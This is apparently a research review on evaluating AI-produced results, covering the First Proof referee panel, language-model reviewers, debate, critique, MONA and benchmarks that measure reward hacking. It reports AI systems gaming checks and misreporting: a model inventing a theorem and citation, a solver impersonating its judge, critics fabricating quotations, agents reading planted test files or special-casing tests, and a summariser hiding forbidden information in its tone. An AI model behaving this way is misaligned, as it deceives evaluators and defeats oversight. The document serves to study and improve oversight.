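|---|---|---|---|
| All three must accept | 51% | 1% | 94% |
| Two of three must accept | 90% | 10% | 68% |
| One is enough | 99% | 49% | 34% |

With a champion, the panel loses almost no valid submissions, but two thirds of those it lets through are invalid. This would be a terrible way to assign training rewards. It could work well for choosing which results to examine further before deciding whether to accept them, especially if the next step takes little effort, such as running a program on new inputs.

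Calls for champions rest on earlier findings that negative reviews carry more weight than positive ones. Carson and colleagues found that participants in their experiment gave the two roughly equal weight, so they suggest that a rule using the full set of scores could support risky projects without letting any one reviewer overrule the rest. The two studies don't really conflict, because Carson's participants saw complete sets of scores on a screen, whereas Lane's evaluators were revising their own scores.

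Another proposal is to draw lots among submissions that the panel can't rank. This prevents the panel from using familiarity as a tiebreaker, and it loses nothing if nobody can tell which submission is more likely to be good. But if the scores do contain information, a lottery discards it. A lottery also can't determine whether a proof is correct. For AI results, it is probably best used to decide which of many plausible ones get scarce specialist time.

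Nobody seems to have measured how many valid and invalid submissions either scheme would accept in practice.

### The second batch of First Proof

First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not published, is the closest test of an expert panel on AI results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a round with ten problems from ten areas of mathematics. Each problem had a human solution of at most eight pages that another expert had refereed.

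The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. Three were harnesses, meaning software that calls publicly available models many times and checks their work. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. A technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 submissions.

Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade them. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each submission to two or three referees. A referee therefore had at most four solutions to read, each of up to 12 pages, which is a very light workload compared with that of most panels. Referees could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but were told to make their own judgements. An editorial board then turned their recommendations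 into one verdict:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

The first two grades counted as a pass, so 17 of the 39 submissions (44 percent) passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus's result may understate its ability, since timeouts apparently corrupted some of its runs.

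The referees mostly agreed. For most submissions, the editors' summaries describe a unanimous recommendation or a shared view of the main fault. They mention two clear splits, one over whether a correct solution to problem 1 was flawless or needed minor revisions, and the other over whether a solution to problem 8 needed major revisions or should be rejected. Neither split affected whether the submission passed. By contrast, the two NeurIPS committees each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

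Agreement was easier because the referees knew what a solution had to prove, judged mainly correctness, and could pass any number of submissions. They also worked in the same place and could talk, so their verdicts were not completely independent. The comparison with NeurIPS therefore suggests that panels disagree much less when they have a precise question and enough time to answer it, but it doesn't show that mathematicians are better reviewers.

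### How the referees treated unexpected proofs

At least five of the passing submissions differed substantially from the human solution. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. On problem 9, which asked for a way to count certain algebraic quantities, three systems gave answers that differed from each other and from the human one, and all three passed.

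Problem 3 was a harder test of the referees' openness. It concerns a weighted average of coin flips, where each coin comes up heads with probability *p*, and asks for which *p* the average is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The human solution connects this to a famous conjecture in combinatorics and proves that the property holds for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that connection, but it proved the property for *p* = 1/k, and for *p* = 2/k when *k* is at least 6. The second family seems to be new. It also found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. A referee who used the human solution as a checklist might have failed ProofCouncil's answer, but all three referees considered the mathematics correct and novel and recommended minor revisions.

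The panel also caught submissions that could have fooled a less expert reader. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deduced the answer from it. All three referees noticed. In its solution to problem 5, the system cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would have struggled to find that error.

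These cases are encouraging, but they are few and don't give an error rate. No second panel graded the same submissions independently, and the organisers planted no flaws. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) nevertheless uses the referees' verdicts as the correct answers to test automatic proof checkers, so any mistakes by the panel would carry over into that test.

The referees' reports also suggest that a panel should check the most difficult step first, because AI solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". First Proof had asked the people who contributed problems to write down in advance how their proof worked, what was new in it and how hard the problem was. For problem 8, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang predicted that finding the right construction would be easier than verifying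 it. ProofCouncil's solution failed at what appears to be that verification step. An evaluator who already knows a solution can use it to identify the difficulty that any valid proof must overcome.

### What the referees disputed

The referees had more trouble with the boundaries between grades than with the mathematics. Some asked the editors how to distinguish minor from major revisions. The editors replied that an error or gap called for minor revisions if the referee was confident enough in a knowledgeable mathematician's ability to fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. Otherwise, it called for major revisions.

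The disputed solution to problem 8 shows why this boundary is hard to draw. It cited two papers for a "fact" it relied on, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. After spending a lot of time on the missing step, the referees concluded that the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and the editors rejected the submission. That is the right verdict on a proof, but someone looking for discoveries would not want a plain rejection to lose a probably true statement that experts have ideas about how to prove.

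Citations caused a different problem. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had also contributed the problem. ProofCouncil followed parts of the proof line by line and reused its labels, but didn't cite it. The organisers wrote that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper immediately. But they had told referees not to grade a comprehensible, correct solution below minor revisions, however bad its citations, so ProofCouncil's solution passed. A referee, evidently Schwartz, complained that another system's bibliography omitted his own paper. The animal names hid which system had written a solution, but they couldn't prevent a referee from having a personal interest in it.

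For the third batch, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems correctly but had adequate citations in only seven solutions. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the figures were seven and four. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, though *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that four received full marks for it. A single grade would have hidden these differences. The third batch had no separate mark for novelty or importance, so it doesn't test that part of the idea.

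The organisers also introduced negative marks for incorrect solutions, while a blank answer or one that the system labelled as partial scored zero for correctness. This penalises an AI system for wasting a referee's time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, a system maximising its expected score should submit only when its chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). With *c* = 1, that is 50 percent. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems blank.

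The penalty may lead a system to withhold some correct but unconventional proofs, because it is probably less certain about a strange proof than about a familiar one. The panel never sees these proofs, so nobody can count them from the referees' reports. Evaluators could avoid this by letting systems submit doubtful solutions without a penalty, provided the systems clearly label them as such.

### Language models as reviewers

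Thirty specialists can't grade everything that AI systems produce, but language models could do some of the reviewing. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better on every measure they could construct than human reviews that editors and authors had considered unusually good. They also mention two smaller comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know who had written each review preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

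A review can be detailed and helpful and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four language models review 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6 percent recommended major revision or rejection, with rates ranging from 17.5 percent for the most lenient model to 100 percent for the harshest. Hamroun then added one serious flaw to each manuscript, and the models detected between 17 and 60.5 percent of these flaws.

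Not all the harsh verdicts were false rejections, because human reviewers also ask for major revisions to papers that journals eventually publish. But a model that gives every paper a harsh verdict doesn't help identify which ones deserve it. An evaluator could also get a much higher or lower rejection rate just by switching models.

There is little evidence on whether language models favour or penalise unusual work. King and Worthington, citing a 2025 study by Shin and colleagues, raise the concern that AI reviewers fail to recognise or reward novelty. But the AI reviewer in the PRISM benchmark called contributions novel more often than human reviewers did. Both could easily be true of the same model if it described almost everything as novel and gave no extra credit for it. Hamroun's study did not compare conventional papers with unconventional ones, and all the papers in it had satisfied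 editors at prominent journals.

We still lack a test that mixes valid solutions of both kinds with flawed ones and counts how many of each a model rejects. First Proof is a good starting point because it publishes its submissions and referee reports. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* draws its test set from these materials, but the set contains 13 flawed proofs and only three correct ones. A checker that wrongly rejected a third of all valid proofs would still have about a 30 percent chance of accepting all three.

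## Using debate, critique and explanation when the evaluator cannot check the result

The referees in First Proof could follow the proofs they graded, but some AI results will be too long or unfamiliar for any available expert to follow, and not all of these will come with a formal proof or a good test. Research on this problem, known as *scalable oversight*, often studies how one AI system can help a weaker evaluator judge another. Two models can debate by arguing for opposite answers, or a model can write a critique that lists the faults in a piece of work. Another approach tries to avoid the problem by training a system to take only steps that its overseer can endorse in advance.

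A true answer that looks wrong is a hard case for all of these methods, because the evaluator initially doubts it and can't check it.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. A typical version works like this:

1. Two copies of a strong model receive the same question and opposite answers to defend.
2. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, and each tries to expose mistakes in the other's case.
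3. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Proponents of debate hope that true answers are easier to defend, because a false answer must rest on a false claim that the opponent can point to. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. Debate is attractive for unconventional work because a true answer that looks wrong at least has a model arguing for it.

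*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts two studies from 2024. Akbir Khan's team had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see, and debate beat consultancy. Zachary Kenton's team found smaller gains on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see all the relevant material. Some of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. An evaluator who can't follow a strange proof is usually in the second situation, because they have the whole proof in front of them.

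The 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared debate with consultancy on claims about Covid and the climate. With GPT-4o as the judge, a confidently wrong consultant sharply reduced accuracy. Debate was more robust, though its results depended on which debater spoke first and how strong the debating models were.

The best evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general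 topic, so the true answer looked wrong to them.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50 percent even if the debates had only confused the judges into guessing. The 7.6 points above that level are better evidence that debate favours the truth, though the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten after a debate.

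When several people judged the same question and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, members of a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members of a wrong minority adopted the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Anyone who recognises an unconventional solution is likely to start in the minority, which is another reason to record individual verdicts before a discussion.

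Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

A debater can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, but a model trained to win debates could well sway people more.

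Both experiments used questions with known answers, because judges can't be scored without them. Experts already accepted the true answers or a story's author had supplied them, and the debaters could draw on familiar evidence for them. An advocate for an original result may have much less evidence to cite.

### Training a critic to win

The results above come from models that nobody had trained to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train them, on competition-style mathematics problems:

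1. A model writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a critic and argues that the solution is wrong.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by adding comments in which it pretended to be the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this about 90 percent of the time. The judge became more approving while the solutions got worse. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained it with the answer key, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy with a critic also did not collapse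 after its peak. This is good evidence that debate can reduce false acceptances in training.

False rejections are a bigger concern, because the critic gets more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this instruction, and by the end the critic rarely conceded. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed.

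In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at great length. The untrained solver in the main experiments got nearly two thirds of its answers right, so if accuracy was similar in the early experiments, most of the critic's wins were rejections of correct answers. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle error. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

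Another of their experiments suggests that knowing the correct verdict isn't enough to convince a judge of it. The model learned to classify solutions accurately when trained to do so. But when the researchers rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy. An advocate for a true answer that looks wrong could easily have the same difficulty.

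These problems had answer keys, and the judge only had to decide whether the final number was right. So the experiment can't show how a trained critic would treat a correct proof that used an unfamiliar method.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate has a deeper problem with long arguments. Suppose a model gives a 10,000-step argument for a false claim, and finding the one bad step would take more computing power than anybody has. The opposing model may correctly identify the conclusion as false but be unable to find the bad step. If it challenges a step anyway, that step will almost certainly be sound.

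This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that the problem arose naturally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020, so a debater doesn't have to be especially cunning to benefit from it.

The problem also affects true answers, because a correct argument of 10,000 steps looks the same to the judge as the false one. In both cases, the opponent can't point to a mistake. A judge who accepts whatever survives a challenge will accept the false argument too, but distrusting long arguments would mean also rejecting the correct one.

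One solution is to require the whole argument in a form that a person could check, but that gives up debate's main advantage, which is that the judge only has to examine one small disputed point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game:

1. A *prover* divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. An *estimator* gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
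4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover now has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give low probabilities to the smaller claims, and the prover can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

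An honest prover can win too, but only if its argument is *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent steps that must all be correct is unstable. If each step has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰), but if each has a 99 percent chance, the conclusion has only about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). A difference of less than one percentage point per step determines whether the conclusion is probably true or probably false, and few people could estimate probabilities that precisely.

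The protocol rejects a true claim when the prover can find only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false rejections because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. This probably affects original work more than ordinary work, since a new result often depends on a single chain of reasoning, while an established one is supported by several. The prover needs only one stable argument, though, so it could look for independent evidence, such as tests of a program or special cases of a theorem.

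The guarantees are mathematical and depend on assumptions about the problem and the debaters. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Critics that list faults

Critique needs only one extra model, a critic that reads a piece of work and lists possible flaws. The evaluator then decides which criticisms to accept.

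*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique code. The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and then to rate critiques of those programs. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

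It also reported more bugs that did not exist. The team found that a critique with more complaints was more likely to include the real bug, but also a trivial or imaginary one. They could adjust this balance with a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one using a quality score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which included more real bugs and more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training.

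Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. These contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, but they still reported more nonexistent bugs than contractors working without it. A critic can therefore make a human evaluator more thorough and also more likely to reject valid work.

The experiments don't show how much more likely, because both sets of test programs contained known bugs. In a correct program, every bug a critic reports is imaginary. The search makes this worse because it forces the critic to pick passages to comment on. An unusual but correct program would presumably get more such comments than an ordinary one.

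The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. But the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and the 6 percent comes from a separate check without that selection. Some reviewers may also have believed faults that CriticGPT invented. CriticGPT clearly found real mistakes that people had missed, but the two percentages don't measure how many.

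Elasky and colleagues provide better evidence on false rejection because they measured both false acceptance and false rejection. They used programming-contest problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In three of the five pairs of models they tested, adding the critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy. The judge's rate of rejecting correct answers stayed roughly the same.

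That result is encouraging, and the critics' freedom to agree probably helped. When they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers rather than inventing faults. Unlike the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, they were not trained to win.

In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge mostly stopped checking for itself. In one of these pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. An evaluator that does this will reject a strange but correct result if the critic objects to it, so it seems sensible to require the judge to confirm each alleged fault before counting it.

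The first critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. But Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from the solver helped when the judge was very weak and the critic had learned to bluff. Allowing a reply takes little extra effort when an evaluator is about to reject a possible discovery, so it is probably worth keeping for those cases.

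All the tasks had known answers. The published rates also combine conventional and unconventional solutions, so evaluators could have wrongly rejected a large share of the unconventional ones without it showing in the rates. The same problem applies to transcript reviewers.

### Rewarding only steps the overseer can endorse

Debate and critique are meant to help an evaluator understand more. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider that this may not be enough. They argue that when an AI system uses a strategy nobody understands, people can't always tell whether it has discovered something good or found a flaw in the reward. They therefore train the system so that it has no incentive to learn such strategies.

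MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step:

1. The system proposes an action.
2. An overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training rewards the action for its immediate result and for this approval, but not for anything that happens later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions to maximise

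reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval

A system trained in the ordinary way may learn to take a harmless-looking step because it makes an exploit possible later. Under MONA, the later reward does not count towards the earlier step, so the system gains nothing from preparing an exploit unless the overseer approves of that step.

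Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. An agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in two, which doubles its reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the figures from the published data and adds a small experiment with an overseer that had to learn what to approve:

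| Training method | Runs that exploited the camera | Runs that did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows show a very large effect, but the exact approval came from a strategy that already did the task properly. The last row is hard to interpret because Heath trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent may not have had time to learn the task.

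MONA does not prevent single-step exploits, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. It also stops working if the approval depends on results. In another experiment, the agent had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, even though knowing the nationality would have helped predict the right decision. When the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model decided the case from the summary, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

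This creates a serious problem for true answers that look wrong. Often the only way to learn that a strange strategy is good is to see it work, but MONA's overseer must not use that evidence. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA", because people did not foresee its value. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and fix most exploits. They intend it for much more capable systems, whose exploits people might not notice.

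The loss is smaller than it may seem, because an overseer can recognise a good plan without being able to invent it. The system can also explain an unusual step before the overseer judges it, though a persuasive explanation could lead the overseer to approve a bad step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could ask a research team or a prediction market to assess a step, which would let the overseer approve a wider range of strategies.

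The MONA experiments don't measure how many good strategies the method would lose. In the grid world, the intended solution was to push in one box, which any overseer could foresee. A useful test would include a legitimate strategy that works better than the obvious one but looks like a mistake at first, and would measure how often the trained system still finds it.

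## Measuring a protocol's errors and setting its thresholds

Many of these review methods have a published detection rate, but few studies report how often a method rejects valid work, and studies almost never count unconventional solutions separately. Evaluators who plan to rely on a protocol (a fixed procedure for reaching a verdict) can measure these rates by running it on submissions whose correct verdicts they already know.

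### What to put in the test set

The test set needs errors, exploits, ordinary valid solutions and unconventional valid solutions, because each kind can reveal a different fault. A protocol that looks for suspicious behaviour may catch every exploit but still accept errors, because an honest mistake leaves nothing suspicious in the transcript. Evaluators need ordinary valid solutions to tell whether the protocol is too strict in general, and unconventional ones to tell whether it penalises unfamiliar methods. They should report a separate error rate for each kind, because ordinary solutions would usually dominate an average. A protocol for judging discoveries also needs off-target solutions and rediscoveries in its test set.

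Measuring a protocol's errors requires correct verdicts from a source more reliable than the protocol, and a person's quick review may not be reliable enough. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with planted shortcuts and at first took the grader's exploit flags for false alarms. On closer inspection, peralice found that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly, but importantly, from those in its code.

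Checking only the flagged submissions isn't enough to measure how often a judge flags honest ones. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) asked three models to pass 1,860 tasks without solving them. A model judge classified 3,632 of the 4,848 passing runs as exploits. The researchers manually checked 49 task environments with such runs and found no false alarms. Even if those 49 were a random sample, up to about 6 percent of the flagged runs, or about 215, could still be honest. If the 1,216 runs the judge cleared were all honest, it could be flagging about 15 percent of honest runs.

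Evaluators should also decide what counts as a good result before they run the test. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) registered such targets in advance for a study of coding agents. One automatic rule was supposed to catch at least 80 percent of exploits but caught 45 percent. Without that target, it would have been easy to call 45 percent promising.

### ImpossibleBench and certain exploits

The exploits are the easiest part of the set to label with certainty. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues achieve this by making honest success impossible:

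1. They take a coding task and its tests from an existing benchmark.
2. A language model changes the tests so that they contradict the written task. It either changes one expected answer or adds a second test that demands a different answer for the same input.
3. For tasks from larger software projects, they run the original correct solution and an empty one against the changed tests, and drop the task if either passes.
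4. They count every pass as an exploit.

In one task, for example, the correct answer for one input is 2, but the changed test requires 3. The third step removed 8.8 percent of the tasks with one changed answer and 3.4 percent of those with contradictory tests.

This gave the researchers a large supply of exploits for testing model judges. The judges caught 86 to 89 percent of exploits on programming-contest problems. On the larger projects, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. A judge missed one exploit involving a program that was supposed to stop using outdated names for two settings. The changed test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent complied and called this "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation.

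A pass is certain to be an exploit only if the agent can see the changed tests. When the researchers hid them, most of the few agents that still passed had written unusually general solutions that happened to accommodate the contradiction.

Ghosh used the contest problems to measure both kinds of mistake. Three Claude 5.5 models produced 55 exploits on impossible tasks and 202 passes on the original versions. A model judge caught all 55 exploits and flagged five of the 202 passes. Fixed rules, such as checking for edited test files, caught only 27 exploits and flagged the same number of passes. Allowing for chance, the judge probably catches at least 95 percent of such exploits and flags between 1 and 6 percent of passes on the original tasks.

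These are excellent results, but the exploits were easy to recognise. All 55 added a special case for the impossible test, and the agents disclosed this whenever Ghosh asked them for a final report. In a separate test, the judge also caught all 140 scripted exploits, including some with encoded answers.

The five flags on the original tasks weren't clear mistakes either. In three cases, the agent had adapted its program to fit a faulty test in the original benchmark. In the other two, it had tried to install a software package without network access. Zhong and colleagues also found that most of the flagged runs they examined on unchanged tasks were exploits. Impossible tasks therefore let us label exploits with certainty, but not honest work. The flag rate on the original tasks is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

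### Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) plants an opportunity to cheat in tasks that agents can also solve honestly. Each of the 89 tasks in a revised version of Terminal Bench gets a folder called `admin` that contains the task's real solution and tests, as if somebody had left them there by accident. A monitoring program records every time the agent reads or writes one of these files, so nobody has to interpret the transcript. A script can add the folder to any task in the same format.

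The researchers ran five models under five sets of instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files under three of them:

| Model | No added instruction | General warning not to exploit vulnerabilities | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
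| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because evaluators can ask a model not to cheat but usually don't know which vulnerabilities exist. The figures are lower limits on cheating because the monitor can't detect exploits that don't involve the planted files.

The monitor shows that an agent accessed a file, but whether this was an exploit can be debatable. The researchers say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only describes what the files are for. With no added instruction, an agent could reasonably think it was allowed to look. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, matched its program to the reference solution they contained, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The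 case is clearer when the instructions forbid reading the folder, although GLM-5.2 then reasoned it could still run the scripts as long as it did not read them.

An evaluator who uses these runs as test material should label the behaviour and the result separately, because an agent may read the solution and still write a valid program of its own.

### A matching test for unconventional solutions

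Neither benchmark includes a set of unconventional valid solutions whose labels are certain, nor do EvilGenie, TRACE or HackBench. Some existing material is suitable, such as the proofs and disproofs of Erdős conjectures that Lean's Comparator accepted and the unusual solutions that passed in First Proof's second batch. But a panel had to accept the First Proof solutions, so they may not include the valid solutions that reviewers are most likely to reject.

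An evaluator could make a larger set by reversing the idea behind ImpossibleBench:

1. Choose tasks for which a computer can check an answer completely, for example by running a program on every possible input or checking a formal proof.
2. Identify the main step in the reference solution, and ask AI systems to solve the task without it.
3. Keep the solutions that pass the complete check.
4. Give them to the protocol with the original task and no mention of the restriction.

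Every rejection would then be a false rejection. If the protocol's reviewers read transcripts, the evaluator would also have to remove references to the restriction, because a reviewer who saw them would expect an unusual method. Solutions made this way may be more awkward than ones a system finds by itself, so it would be worth including some of those too.

### How many solutions the test needs

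Suppose a protocol wrongly rejects a share *r* of unconventional valid solutions. The chance that it accepts *n* independent ones in a row is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the false rejection rate *r* is 5 percent, the chance of accepting 59 genuine solutions in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 percent. A test with 59 genuine solutions and no rejections therefore puts the false rejection rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Putting it below 1 percent with the same confidence would take 299 solutions without a rejection. Ghosh uses the same arithmetic in a pilot study where a small model hid none of its failures in 36 runs, which puts its true rate of hiding failures below about 8 percent.

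A good protocol could easily fail the test with 59 solutions. A protocol with a true error rate of 2 percent has only about a 30 percent chance of accepting all of them (0.98⁵⁹). A larger test can allow for some rejections. One rejection among 93 solutions still puts the rate below 5 percent, as do six rejections among 234. A protocol with a 2 percent error rate would have about an 80 percent chance of passing the 234-solution test.

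The solutions also have to be independent. Fifty-nine versions of one clever trick mostly test whether the protocol accepts that trick. Repeated runs by one agent can also lack independence. In their earlier work with text games, Roth and colleagues let models remember previous games and found that a model that had exploited a game once almost always did so again. They avoided this problem by counting each series of games only once in their exploit rate.

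### Current exploit rates

As in peer review, the meaning of a verdict also depends on the base rate. Recent measurements of how often models exploit tasks vary enormously:

| Date | Test | Model | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Gray Swan's tracker | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| November 2026 | Tasks with planted shortcuts | Claude Fable 5.2 | about 10% |
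| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 30% |
| November 2026 | Impossible contest problems | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% |
| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% |
| July 2026 | AISI's cybersecurity tasks | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| | | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December figures from the AI safety company Gray Swan. The tracker uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, so 0.8 percent is probably only one or two exploits. The November figures come from peralice and Ghosh. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the AISI figures, which count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded.

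Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is about ten times higher on peralice's tasks than on Ghosh's. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate varies even more. Roth and colleagues report that it exploited at most 2 percent of EvilGenie tasks but at least 78 percent of impossible tasks. These tests offer different opportunities to cheat, so a published rate is a poor guide to how often a model will cheat on an evaluator's own tasks.

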